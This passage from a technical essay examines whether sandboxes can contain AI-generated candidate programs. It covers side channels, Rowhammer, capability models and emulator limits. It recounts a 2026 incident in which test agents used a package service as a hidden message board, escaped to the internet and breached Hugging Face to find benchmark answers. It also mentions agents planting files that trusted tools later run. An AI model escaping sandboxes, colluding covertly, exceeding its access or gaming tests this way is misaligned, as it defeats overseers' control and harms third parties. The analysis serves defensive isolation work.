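Another flaw from 2018, L1 Terminal Fault, let a guest on affected Intel processors bypass the hypervisor's page tables and speculatively read data in a core's nearest cache. Turning off two-stage translation would have fixed this in software but slowed guests too much. Cloud companies instead cleared the cache before running a guest and kept guests that didn't trust each other from running on the same core at the same time.

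Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues showed in *Rain* that these measures were not enough. The hypervisor could still run on the same core as a guest, and it contained code that could speculatively load another guest's data into the cache. Combined with the old flaw, this code exposed the data. Developers had considered such code harmless because it left no readable trace by itself.

On Google's cloud, the team took an average of 15 hours to obtain a web server's encryption key from another virtual machine. On Amazon's cloud, it got only unimportant host data, because AWS had already removed guests' private memory from the hypervisor's address space. Both companies had given permission, and the team attacked only its own virtual machines. Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks. Linux's developers removed the piece of code in 2025, and Google added a broader separation of memory.

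VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, exploits the processor's branch predictor. According to the researchers' summary, quoted by Openwall (2025), the predictor doesn't distinguish between host and guest on any AMD Zen processor, so a guest can influence predictions made for the host. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* adds that older Intel processors are also vulnerable.

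OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports a leak of 32 bytes (256 bits) a second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take one second to read, but the researchers needed about 18 minutes to get a disk-encryption key, presumably because they first had to find it. Linux now clears the predictor's records when control returns from a guest to the hypervisor's ordinary process. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing measures can protect the company's processors.

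These times make a strict time limit useful. A candidate that runs for one minute on a fresh machine could not complete either attack as demonstrated, though it could finish the covert transfer in the example above. Attacking the hardware also currently seems harder than attacking the software. Trail of Bits' agent tended to search for new software flaws even on a machine with its hardware protections turned off.

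### Rowhammer and integrity

Speculative leaks affect confidentiality, but a hardware fault can also let a candidate program change memory it isn't allowed to write to. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Yoongu Kim and colleagues, 2014) showed that reading one row repeatedly in quick succession can disturb the charges in neighboring rows and change their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. These errors occurred in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested.

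Page tables can't prevent this, because the candidate reads only its own memory. The tables are also stored in memory, so they can suffer errors too. Suppose a hypervisor's table maps a guest page to host page 9,312, and the bit worth 32 in that number changes from 1 to 0. The entry now points to page 9,280, which may belong to the evaluator. In 2015, Google researchers used similar errors to gain control of a Linux kernel from an ordinary program.

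GPUs have the same weakness. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes an attack that changed a single bit in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 and reduced an AI model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. This matters for the matrix evaluator if it keeps reference answers on the GPU that runs the candidate.

Memory chips refresh rows that seem to be under attack, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that get past these defenses. Error-correcting memory repairs single-bit errors and detects many larger ones. In tests on the A6000, turning on error correction slowed AI workloads by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. Leaving unused rows between programs also helps but wastes memory.

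A candidate running in the small emulator would have great difficulty reading a memory row often enough to disturb neighboring rows. The emulator's 65,536-byte array usually fits in the processor's caches, so the candidate's reads rarely reach main memory, and each read takes many processor cycles. The isolation proof still has to assume that memory keeps its values, but the emulator's design makes that assumption easier to satisfy.

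### Partitions, time protection and dedicated cores

The thorough way to stop timing leaks is to prevent programs from affecting each other's speed. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) built this into an experimental version of seL4. When two domains take turns on one core, the system does the following:

1. It gives each domain memory pages that use different parts of the shared cache, so neither can push out the other's data.
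2. It gives each domain its own copy of most of the kernel, because shared kernel code would leave traces in the cache as well.
3. When the core changes from one domain to the other, the kernel clears the caches and prediction records that belong to that core.
4. The kernel then waits until a fixed time has passed since the change began. Clearing takes longer if the first domain changed a lot of data, so without the wait the delay itself would carry information.

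Suppose clearing takes between 20 and 60 microseconds, so the kernel has to allow 60 every time. That uses 0.6% of the processor's time if domains change every 10 milliseconds, and 6% if they change every millisecond. Each domain also has less cache, which slows programs that need a lot of it.

Unlike adding noise, this method could in principle reduce a channel's capacity to zero. But the kernel can clear only what the processor allows, and Ge and colleagues found that existing processors did not offer complete control. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2021) added one instruction for this purpose to an open-source RISC-V processor. The instruction closed all five timing channels they tested and required very little extra hardware. The processor was much simpler than those used in servers, and the proof that time protection works in seL4 is unfinished.

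Giving each program its own core avoids the need to clear anything between programs, but fewer programs fit on a machine. DeepSeek can run 800 microVMs on one server, whereas a server with 128 cores could run at most 128 if each had its own core. The cores also usually share a larger cache and the main memory, so some timing channels and the risk of Rowhammer remain. Running each program on a separate machine removes those too, but requires even more hardware.

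A simpler way for the matrix evaluator to keep the reference answer confidential is to calculate it only after the candidate has stopped and its output has been saved. The candidate can't learn the answer through a side channel because the answer doesn't exist while the candidate is running. This removes the secret that the candidate would gain most from reading, but it doesn't protect other secrets on the machine or prevent Rowhammer.

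### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The escapes so far show that particular systems failed, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many serious escape attempts were unsuccessful. Organizers of contests such as Vercel's could supply that number by recording every attempt, including the time and model use involved.

A better version of Trail of Bits' test would start the agent inside a fully updated Firecracker guest, with the jailer and hardware protections on, and repeat the attempt on several kinds of server. If n independent attempts all fail, we can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 3/n. It would take 300 failures in a row to put the rate below 1%, and 30,000 to put it below 1 in 10,000. The result would apply only to that configuration and to agents of similar ability, so testers would have to repeat the test as models improve.

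The rate at which AI systems find serious flaws in KVM and the kernel code around it would also help show whether the trusted computing base is becoming sound. It probably is if they find fewer each year while searching at least as hard. If the rate doesn't fall, operators should expect more escapes, even from well-maintained microVMs.

For hardware, the useful measurement is the capacity of the channels that remain on production machines with all defenses on. Processor makers would also have to state which shared parts the system can clear or divide, because neither measurements nor proofs can cover parts known only to the manufacturer.

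## Whether authority leaks through capabilities and permitted services

Even if the kernel, hypervisor and processor all work as designed and keep each candidate program from reading or writing memory outside its own, the candidate still has to receive inputs and return results, and it may need files or services. It may use these to cause effects that nobody intended. Supporters of capabilities think an operator can prevent this by giving the candidate only the right references. But rights can pass between programs in ways that are hard to foresee, and a program that never gains a new right may still get a more powerful program to act for it.

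### The safety question of 1976

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether anyone could work out in advance where rights might end up. Their model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each program, a column for each program or file, and a set of rights in each cell. Programs change the table through fixed commands. Each command may check that certain rights are present, and then carries out a list of basic operations, which enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a program or file. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

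If *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *read* into (friend, file).

A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a given right.

If programs could not create anything, a computer could in principle answer the question by trying every possible table. With s programs, o columns and r kinds of right, there are at most 2<sup>s × o × r</sup> tables, which is a huge number even for a small system, but finite. When programs can create things, the number of tables has no limit because the table can keep growing.

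Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system of this kind. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. Each cell of the tape becomes a program in the access matrix, and rights record what the cell contains. Here is a tape with the symbols A, B and C, where the machine is at the second cell in state q:

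| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | A | own | |
| Cell 2 | | B, q | own |
| Cell 3 | | | C, end |

The *own* rights record the order of the cells, and *end* marks the last one. Each rule of the Turing machine becomes a command that changes a few rights, and creating a program adds a cell to the tape. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can predict for every machine whether this will happen, so no algorithm can answer every safety question either.

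According to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, whether authority can leak remains undecidable even when programs cannot delete rights or destroy anything, so that rights only accumulate.

An engineer may still be able to prove that a particular sandbox is safe despite this result. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to checking whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can do this for every grammar, but people have proved that many useful grammars are unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm that decides safety when each command performs a single operation, but they considered such systems unrealistic because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the original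 analysis of how hard this restricted case is.

### Take and grant

A designer can also choose rules that make the question easy to answer. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented such a system in the same year, and the time to check it grows only in proportion to its size. It became known as the take-grant model.

The model represents programs and files as points, and rights as labeled arrows between them. Only four rules can change the diagram:

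- **Take:** a program with the *take* right over something can copy any right that it holds.
- **Grant:** a program with the *grant* right over something can give it any right that the program itself holds.
- **Create:** a program can create a new point and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a program can give up its own rights.

Suppose an evaluator can read the reference answers and has the *take* right over a candidate, perhaps so that it can collect the candidate's results. The candidate has no rights over the evaluator, so the arrangement looks safe. But the right to read the answers can still reach the candidate:

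1. The candidate creates an object and gives itself *take* and *grant* over it.
2. The evaluator uses its *take* right over the candidate to copy the *grant* right over the new object.
3. The evaluator uses that right to give the object permission to read the answers.
4. The candidate takes the permission from the object.

In a diagram that contains only active programs, a program can obtain a right exactly when a chain of *take* and *grant* arrows connects it to a program that has the right. Each arrow in the chain can point either way. A computer can check this by following the arrows from one end, so the time grows only with the size of the diagram. Files and other passive objects complicate the rule, but the check is still fast.

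The check assumes that every program may cooperate in the leak. An evaluator that follows its code would never carry out the third step, so the check may report leaks that will not happen. A finding that no leak is possible is more useful, because it holds however the candidate behaves. But that finding covers only rights, and a program that can read a secret may pass on the information without passing on the right to read it.

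### Boebert's shared segment

In 1984 the security researcher Earl Boebert used a small example to argue that an ordinary capability machine could not protect secrets in a system with two levels of secrecy. In such a system, a program may read only data at or below its own level and write only data at or above it. These rules should stop secret information from moving to the lower level.

Miller and colleagues retell the example with two programs, Alice at the low level and Bob at the high level, and one segment of memory at each level. The rules give them these rights:

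| | Low segment | High segment |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Read and write | Write |
| Bob | Read | Read and write |

Bob must not be able to write to the low segment. However:

1. Alice stores her capability for writing to the low segment in the low segment itself.
2. Bob, who may read that segment, loads the capability.
3. Bob reads a secret from the high segment and uses Alice's capability to write it to the low segment.
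4. Alice reads the secret.

Every step used a valid capability, and nobody forged anything.

Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but reject one of its assumptions, that a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. KeyKOS and another capability-based operating system, EROS, treat reading data and reading capabilities as separate operations, as CHERI later did in hardware. The designer of a two-level system can then let data cross between levels but keep capabilities from doing so:

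| | Low segment | High segment |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Read and write data and capabilities | Write data only |
| Bob | Read data only | Read and write data and capabilities |

Bob can no longer load Alice's capability, so the leak fails at the second step. In 2000 Jonathan Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a formal verification of the confinement mechanism in EROS. Miller and colleagues cite it as proof that any capability system with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce the two rules.

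Boebert's argument still applies to systems in which a capability is a string of bits, like a password. These systems can't distinguish such a string from other data, so any channel that carries data can also carry capabilities.

Karger (1988), in *Improving security and performance for capability systems*, proposed a different remedy, in which holding a capability is necessary but not sufficient for using an object. When a program first uses a capability, the processor passes control to a small security kernel. The kernel compares the program's security level with the object's and caches only the rights that the rules allow. Later uses go through the cache at full speed. However Bob obtains Alice's capability, he can use it only to read.

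Karger thought KeyKOS separated programs in a way that was too slow. KeyKOS creates confined programs through "factories", which check that a new program holds only the capabilities it should. A high-level program that needs low-level data has to get it through a trusted filter, which takes two calls between programs, whereas Karger's design lets the program read the memory directly. Miller and colleagues reply that the extra call is needed only occasionally, and that by arguing about speed Karger concedes the main point, that KeyKOS does confine programs.

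Karger's version also helps anyone investigating a breach. A capability list shows what one program can use, but an investigator usually needs to know which programs can use a particular object. In a pure capability system, finding those programs means searching every list.

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro say the supposed proofs that capabilities cannot enforce such policies consider only how access rights are arranged and leave out what programs do with those rights. For example, the forwarding object's behavior lets an evaluator withdraw access without changing the candidate's own rights.

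### Capabilities for freed memory

A forwarder can withdraw access to a service, but CHERI programs read memory directly, without going through a forwarder. Yu, Watt and colleagues (2023) note in *Capstone* that CHERI provides spatial safety, which stops a pointer from reaching outside its bounds, but does not extend to some other memory models that secure software may need. One difficulty is that a capability's bounds record where a block of memory is, and they don't change when the block's owner has finished with it.

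Suppose an evaluator gives a candidate program a capability to a 4,096-byte block, frees the block when the test ends, and then reuses it for the next reference answer. If the program kept the capability, the processor will let it read the new answer, because the capability's address, permissions and tag are all still valid.

The seL4 kernel could delete the candidate's copy of the capability, because it records every copy when a program makes it. CHERI programs copy capabilities with ordinary fast instructions, which leave no such record. On CHERI, the usual solution is to quarantine freed blocks, search memory and the registers for capabilities that point to them, and clear the tags on those capabilities before reusing the blocks.

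The cost depends on how often the search runs. If a program frees F megabytes a second, has L megabytes in use, waits until Q megabytes are in quarantine, and can search B megabytes a second, the search takes up this share of its time:

F(L + Q) ÷ (QB)

If F = 100, L = 1,000, Q = 250 and B = 10,000, the share is 100 × 1,250 ÷ 2,500,000, or 5%. Waiting until the quarantine holds 1,000 megabytes reduces the share to 2%, but the program then needs up to twice as much memory. The old capability also keeps working until the search reaches it. That is harmless if the quarantined block holds nothing secret, but the evaluator can't withdraw access at once. For one short test, it is simpler to end the candidate's compartment and clear everything it could reach before reusing the memory.

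### Grants that outlive their task

Coding agents have the same problem on a larger scale. An agent may need access to a file or a network connection for one step of a task and keep that access for the rest of the day. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system that withdraws such access when the step ends.

In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program's interface and carry it through to a second file. The agent starts with the interface file, its test and the command that runs the test. A contract written in advance allows the agent to request the second file during the task, and Portico responds to the request by issuing a handle that works only for that file. Portico cancels the handle once the test passes. The model may still retain the file's name, but it can't use the name to access the file.

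Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the same rights at the same moments and never withdrew them:

| | Portico | Without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Reads allowed after the grant ended | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden writes carried out with an old handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Forbidden actions by a live model told to reuse a handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tasks completed in extra tests on real code | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

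The first three rows confirm that the mechanism works, but the comparison system could not refuse. They don't show how often an agent would reuse an old right without being told to. The last row shows the mechanism's drawback. Some contracts ended a grant too early or gave the agent no way to renew it, and some models did not make another request.

Another set of tests shows the effect of granting too much access at the start, by placing tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach. With full access, the agent broke a rule in every run. A coarse sandbox reduced this only to 86% of runs, while Portico reduced it to zero. However, the same contract set Portico's limits and defined what counted as a violation, so the zero depends on the contract being right. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately put a wrong permission in a contract, Portico enforced that permission.

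### Deputies confused by values

Withdrawing a right from the candidate does not withdraw it from the trusted programs that the candidate communicates with. Capabilities keep Hardy's compiler from becoming a confused deputy, but Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities do not protect every deputy.

They began with an exact definition. Suppose an attacker wants to change certain places in memory. A program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for each of those places, at least one of these is true when the program ends:

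- The final value is the same whatever code the attacker runs.
- The attacker could have written that value there directly.

If the first holds, the attacker has no influence. If the second holds, the attacker didn't need a deputy.

The first example is a version of Hardy's compiler in which the attacker supplies a reference to where the output should go. Capabilities prevent this attack.

Rajani and colleagues then changed the example so that the deputy always writes to the same protected location, copying the value from a location the attacker controls. If the attacker writes 42 there, the protected location ends up holding 42. The attacker never uses a capability for the protected location, because the deputy already has one. The researchers compare this to an attack on a database through a web server. In a third example, the deputy copies nothing, but it reads a true-or-false value from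 the attacker and writes 41 or 42 accordingly, so the attacker can still choose between the two.

Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities are enough if neither the deputy's code nor its initial memory contains a capability to write to any place that the attacker wants to change but can't write to directly. The deputy then has no rights of its own over those places that it could misuse. They say this restriction would make their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes.

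Their alternative tracks where values come from. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that affected it, and refuses to write a value from an untrusted source to a protected place. A faster version tracks only direct copying, so it misses cases where an untrusted value affects the result through a choice, as in the third example. The full version prevents every attack in their model but takes longer to run. CaMeL applies a similar idea by tagging an AI agent's data.

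An evaluator must accept some values from the candidate, since its job is to score the candidate's output. Rajani and colleagues allow for this by letting a programmer mark part of a program as intentionally acting on someone else's behalf, which exempts that part from the definition. Somebody then has to make sure that the marked part is correct. The AlphaEvolve candidates that returned an unexpected type of data influenced such a part, and no restriction on their capabilities would have changed the result.

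### OpenAI's package service

The most serious known case of this kind happened at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI tested AI agents in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. The service could fetch packages from outside, and many sandboxes used the same credential to reach it.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the trouble began two months before the breach at the AI repository Hugging Face:

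| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left notes for one another on the package service | None recorded |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the service | A team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access at about this time |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over the service and scanned the network | An alert led staff to the test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
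| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new work and resumed testing |
| July 8–9 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | None until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Connected the breach to its own agents on July 20 |

The agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to create their first message board, because their shared credential allowed them to write files as well as fetch packages, and each agent could see the others' files. In the first note, an agent asked whether anyone had a missing file. Later messages contained techniques, tools and stolen credentials. After the rebuild, the agents resumed by putting messages in folder names.

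At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to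 take part.

Flaws in isolation also contributed. On July 9, two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. But when one tried to connect to the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It reached the internet only through the package service, which had the network access the agent lacked.

The alert on July 5 was probably the best chance to prevent the breach. By then staff had found an unauthorized account, unauthorized storage areas and added programs on the service. They fixed the routes they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand why the message board mattered. Cybersecurity tests restarted on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

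After the breach, OpenAI required a microVM for every workload in this environment, initially blocked all outgoing connections, and removed the package service. It now plans two independent layers of network control, and says high-risk work will have no direct or indirect route to the internet apart from stored copies of approved material. It is also building tools to stop a whole class of tests quickly. The microVMs strengthen the boundary around each agent, but they would not have stopped agents from using the message board, since separate virtual machines could still have reached the same service with the same credential.

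### What strict capabilities would have changed

The sandboxes needed to read approved packages, so a strict design would have given each one a capability to do only that. Without the right to create files or folders, the agents could not have left notes in either of the ways they did. Separate credentials for each run would also have made it easier to see which agent had done what.

Capabilities would probably have prevented the earliest route to the internet too. An agent gave the service an outside address, and the service contacted that address using its own network access, much as Hardy's compiler had opened a file that its user named. If the agent had needed to present a capability for the outside server, the request would have failed.

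They would have done less about flaws in the service's own code. On July 13 agents used one such flaw to run their own instructions inside the service and obtain the key it used to sign administrator credentials. A program that takes over a deputy gets all of the deputy's rights, however carefully the deputy checked its callers. The remedy is to give the service fewer rights. A service that only hands out copies of packages another machine has already downloaded needs neither an internet connection nor a signing key.

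Outside OpenAI, most of the credentials were strings of text. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where other agents could read and use them. As in Boebert's example, but on a larger scale, rights were stored as ordinary data in a shared place. A capability system at OpenAI could have removed the shared place but could not have made the credentials harder to copy. To stop copies from working elsewhere, Hugging Face would have had to tie each credential to a particular machine or program.

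Testers could measure these effects by rebuilding the old environment with a simulated internet and running the same kinds of agents on the same unsolved tasks. They would compare the original service with a read-only version, one with no outside connection, and one with both restrictions. A harmless marker placed in one sandbox would show whether information reaches another, and decoy servers would record any connection that gets out. The unsolved tasks are essential because agents that can solve their tasks have much less reason to look for a workaround.

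### Vercel's network filter

In October 2026 Vercel Sandbox had a flaw in its network filter, the part that decides which outside servers a program may contact. Such a filter usually lets the program name any destination and then compares the name with a list. The program therefore has a general ability to make connections, and the operator relies on the filter to block every forbidden one. A mistake in the comparison can open the network even if the virtual machine is sound.

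With strict capabilities, the host would open the approved connections itself and hand them to the program, which could not ask for others. The filter would no longer have to interpret names chosen by the program, so this type of mistake would matter much less. The host would still have to connect to the right server.

The approved server is a harder problem. If it fetches pages for its users or lets them publish files, a capability for using it includes those powers. OpenAI's agents relayed their traffic through a public testing service and a website that takes screenshots, both working as designed. A test should therefore try to reach a forbidden decoy server both directly from the program and through each approved service, and check whether any data arrives there.

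### Files that trusted tools run later

A weakness in AI coding tools from July 2026 let agents write files inside their sandboxes that trusted tools outside later ran. This weakness did not depend on a network, and it is the kind of danger that NVIDIA's ban on changing configuration files is meant to prevent.

This matches the second example of Rajani and colleagues. The agent supplies a value, in this case the contents of a file, to a tool that already has the rights that make the value dangerous. The agent doesn't give the tool a reference to anything the tool shouldn't have.

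An operator could use capabilities to stop the agent from writing to files that other tools treat as instructions. This works for settings that the agent has no reason to change, but a coding agent often has to edit build scripts and tests, which people also run. A stronger measure is to use capabilities to restrict the tools, so that anything they run from the project can use only the project's own files. This would be less convenient for programmers, because build scripts often download packages or use saved passwords.

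To test either measure, an operator could have the agent write a harmless marker command into every type of file it can change. When run, the command would try to read a decoy password stored elsewhere on the computer. Someone would then open the project outside the sandbox, build it, run its tests and save a new version, as a programmer normally would. If any marker reads the password, the agent can get the same access by writing the same file.

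## Whether isolation shown in an emulator holds in production

A marker test provides evidence about the sandbox it ran in, but candidate programs will often run in a different one. Engineers usually try out new isolation designs in emulators, where mistakes do little harm and the hardware doesn't have to exist yet. Much of the early evidence for CHERI, a processor design that builds capabilities into pointers, came from emulators and from programmable chips that imitate a new processor.

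Isolation that holds in an emulator can fail in production for four reasons. The emulator's developers may not have meant it to contain hostile programs. The emulator may leave out the part of a processor that leaks information. The finished chip may include design compromises that the emulated one did not. And the operator may configure or connect the real sandbox differently.

### QEMU's security policy

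QEMU can run a guest with hardware virtualization, through KVM or a similar accelerator, or it can emulate the guest's processor in software. Emulation lets an x86 machine run programs for an Arm processor, or for a processor that nobody has manufactured.

QEMU's developers promise isolation only when the guest uses hardware virtualization and one of a short list of virtual machine types, such as q35 or microvm on x86. In late November 2026, QEMU's security policy still warned that users of software emulation "must not rely on QEMU to provide guest isolation or any security guarantees". The developers treat a flaw that lets an emulated guest escape as an ordinary bug.

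QEMU's developers gave their reason in *docs/system/security*, a message attached to a change in the policy. Much of the code is old and was written without malicious guests in mind, and the project lacks the resources to audit, fix and defend it all.

The QEMU project usually handles some flaws as ordinary bugs, even for guests that its security policy covers. Berrangé proposed a list of these flaws in July 2026, in *Outline some guidelines for security classification*, and the policy now includes such a list. Most of them affect availability. For example, a guest's administrator may be able to crash QEMU, or make it use so much memory that the operator has to limit it from outside.

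QEMU now labels the machine types, accelerators and devices that its developers intend as security boundaries. An operator can configure QEMU not to start anything without that label, but by default it allows everything.

QEMU's security policy states which setups the developers commit to securing, but those setups can still have flaws. Trail of Bits' agent escaped from an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine, which the policy covers. An emulated guest might be harder to escape from, but the developers don't promise that. An operator who needs emulation, perhaps to test a routine compiled for another processor, can run QEMU inside a microVM and rely on the microVM for isolation.

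The same caution applies to CHERI-QEMU, the version of QEMU that emulates a CHERI processor in software because ordinary processors have no CHERI instructions. Capabilities may keep a candidate away from other programs inside the guest while QEMU's own code lets the guest reach the host.

### Translation and stale code

The small emulator with 65,536 bytes of memory read one instruction at a time and followed fixed rules, which made it easy to reason about but slow. If a five-instruction loop runs a million times, such an emulator decodes five million instructions.

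QEMU translates the five instructions into the host's machine code once, stores the result, and runs it a million times. It also links translated blocks so that one can jump straight to the next.

This makes the translator part of the trusted computing base. If it produces a wrong instruction, the host's processor executes that instruction with all the rights of the QEMU process. The stored translations also have to stay up to date. Suppose the candidate overwrites the third instruction in its loop. The small emulator reads the new instruction on the next pass, but QEMU would keep running the old translation unless something alerted it. QEMU's *Translator Internals* describes how it handles this when it emulates a single program:

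1. When QEMU translates a block, it makes the memory page that holds the original instructions read-only.
2. If the candidate writes to that page, the processor stops the write and Linux notifies QEMU.
3. QEMU discards every translation from that page and undoes the links that led to them. It keeps lists of both for this purpose.
4. QEMU makes the page writable again, and the candidate continues.

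When QEMU emulates a whole machine, its memory-translation software enforces write protection. A proof of isolation would have to show that the translator is correct and that no stale translation or link ever survives. SafeJIT shows that engineers can prove similar properties of a translator, but QEMU has no such proof, and its virtual devices would need one too.

### Missing caches and perfect memory

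Even an emulator with no bugs can give misleading results about confidentiality. According to QEMU's *TCG Instruction Counting*, QEMU is not meant to reproduce how long instructions take on real hardware, which requires slower tools that simulate the processor's internal parts. A design can therefore pass every test in QEMU and still leak data through a cache on a real chip.

*SCHERI* (Song, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) explains that CHERI's guarantees apply to the instructions a program officially completes and do not automatically extend to speculative execution. Researchers had already demonstrated attacks on CHERI-Toooba, a speculating CHERI processor. They proposed a rule that a capability the program actually holds must authorize every memory access during speculation.

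That rule keeps a candidate from speculatively reading outside its compartment, but it does not protect a secret that the evaluator is allowed to read, because the evaluator's own code may speculatively use it in a way that leaves a trace.

A later design, BLACKOUT, marks secret data in the hardware and keeps marked values from affecting timing. Song and colleagues found that BLACKOUT could lose the marks. Each program's capability for its stack, the area for temporary data, carries no mark even though it covers some secret data. The compiler avoids reading secrets through this capability, but speculative execution does not always follow the path the compiler planned. The team confirmed two such leaks on BLACKOUT's prototype.

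The SCHERI design treats data on the stack as secret unless it is marked otherwise. Its security proof shows that if a program leaks nothing through timing without speculation, it leaks nothing with speculation either. The proof covers a mathematical model of the processor and leaves out power measurements and electrical faults.

An emulator also leaves out electrical faults, such as the bit flips that Rowhammer causes in a real chip's memory. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) used emulation, so it had to inject faults deliberately. It can therefore help show what a particular fault would do to CHERI's protection, but not how often that fault would occur on a real chip.

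More detailed simulators narrow the gap between emulation and production. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, present gem5-CHERI, which models caches, memory delays and a processor that executes instructions out of order. Its results matched those from CHERI-QEMU on all 313 tests from CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, and on all 25,180 tests of common programming errors.

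This is good evidence that gem5-CHERI enforces the capability rules correctly. But the tests gave the same results on an emulator without realistic timing as on a simulator with it, so they provide little evidence about timing leaks. gem5-CHERI also simulates only one core, so it could miss a leak between cores. It looks up capability tags in a table that takes no simulated time and adds the delays separately, so it could also miss a leak that depends on exactly how a chip handles tags.

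### A correct program that reveals its secret

Adding detail can also break confidentiality even when nobody has made an ordinary mistake. Engineers often prove a property of a simple specification, then prove that the implementation refines it, meaning that the implementation does only what the specification allows. If the specification never lets a candidate write outside its memory, neither does the implementation, but confidentiality does not carry over as easily.

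Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, gives a very small example. A program has a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. Suppose each can hold any whole number from 0 to 255, and the specification is:

choose any value from 0 to 255 for v.

This reveals nothing about h. Now a programmer implements it as:

set v to h.

The value of h is always between 0 and 255, so this choice is permitted and the implementation is correct. But anyone who reads v now knows h exactly. *Checking and Automating Confidentiality Theory in Isabelle/UTP* (2023) credits Jeremy Jacob with highlighting this problem, known as the refinement paradox.

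A processor's manual defines the result of an instruction but usually not the exact time it takes. Suppose an instruction takes 4 cycles on a chip when a secret bit is 0 and 200 when it is 1, but always takes the same time in an emulator. Both follow the manual, but only the chip leaks the bit to a program that can time the instruction.

Morgan's solution is to keep track of the set H of values that the hidden variable could still have, given everything an observer has seen. With the visible and hidden variables unchanged, an implementation is acceptable only if

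H in the specification ⊆ H in the implementation.

The specification above leaves all 256 values possible, but the implementation leaves only one, so it fails. The observer also remembers earlier values, so setting v to h and then immediately to 0 still reveals h. Traces that speculative execution leaves in a cache cause a similar problem.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, show how this can happen in an operating system. Program A may send messages to program B, but B must not send anything to A. In one version of the kernel, A receives an error when B's message queue is full. B can then signal to A by letting the queue fill up or by emptying it. In a safer version, the kernel silently drops the message. Ordinary refinement can accept both versions, because it may compare only the messages in the queues. (The safer version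 has a practical drawback, since A doesn't learn that its message was lost.)

This is harder with several processor cores. In another part of the example, the kernel adds one to a counter before it checks whether a message is allowed, and subtracts one if it isn't. A rejected message leaves the counter unchanged by the end of the call, but a program on another core can read the counter before the subtraction. A proof that compares only the state at the start and end of each call misses this leak.

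Sun and colleagues instead match each step of the implementation with a step in the specification that has the same status under the security policy. They applied this method to ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs in separate partitions. The multicore version had two covert channels already known from the single-core version, and the team proved a corrected version secure. Most earlier methods, including those for seL4, handled only sequential systems. A more recent one covered concurrent systems, but only under strict isolation policies, which don't allow controlled release of information. The new proof still leaves out timing, so it doesn't replace measurements on a chip.

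### From QEMU to the Morello boards

CHERI shows how long hardware can take to catch up with an emulator. The project began in 2010, and Arm's Morello boards became available in January 2022. *An Armful of CHERIs*, which the Microsoft Security Response Center published that month, reports that Microsoft reviewed the security of a prototype of its software on QEMU before any fast CHERI chip existed.

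Before Morello, the most advanced CHERI processor was Toooba, which ran two cores at 50 megahertz on a programmable chip. Morello had four cores at 2.5 gigahertz, 50 times Toooba's clock speed. Toooba's internal design was also closer to that of a mid-1990s processor. Microsoft's engineers considered Toooba too slow and unrealistic for detailed performance tests or large software.

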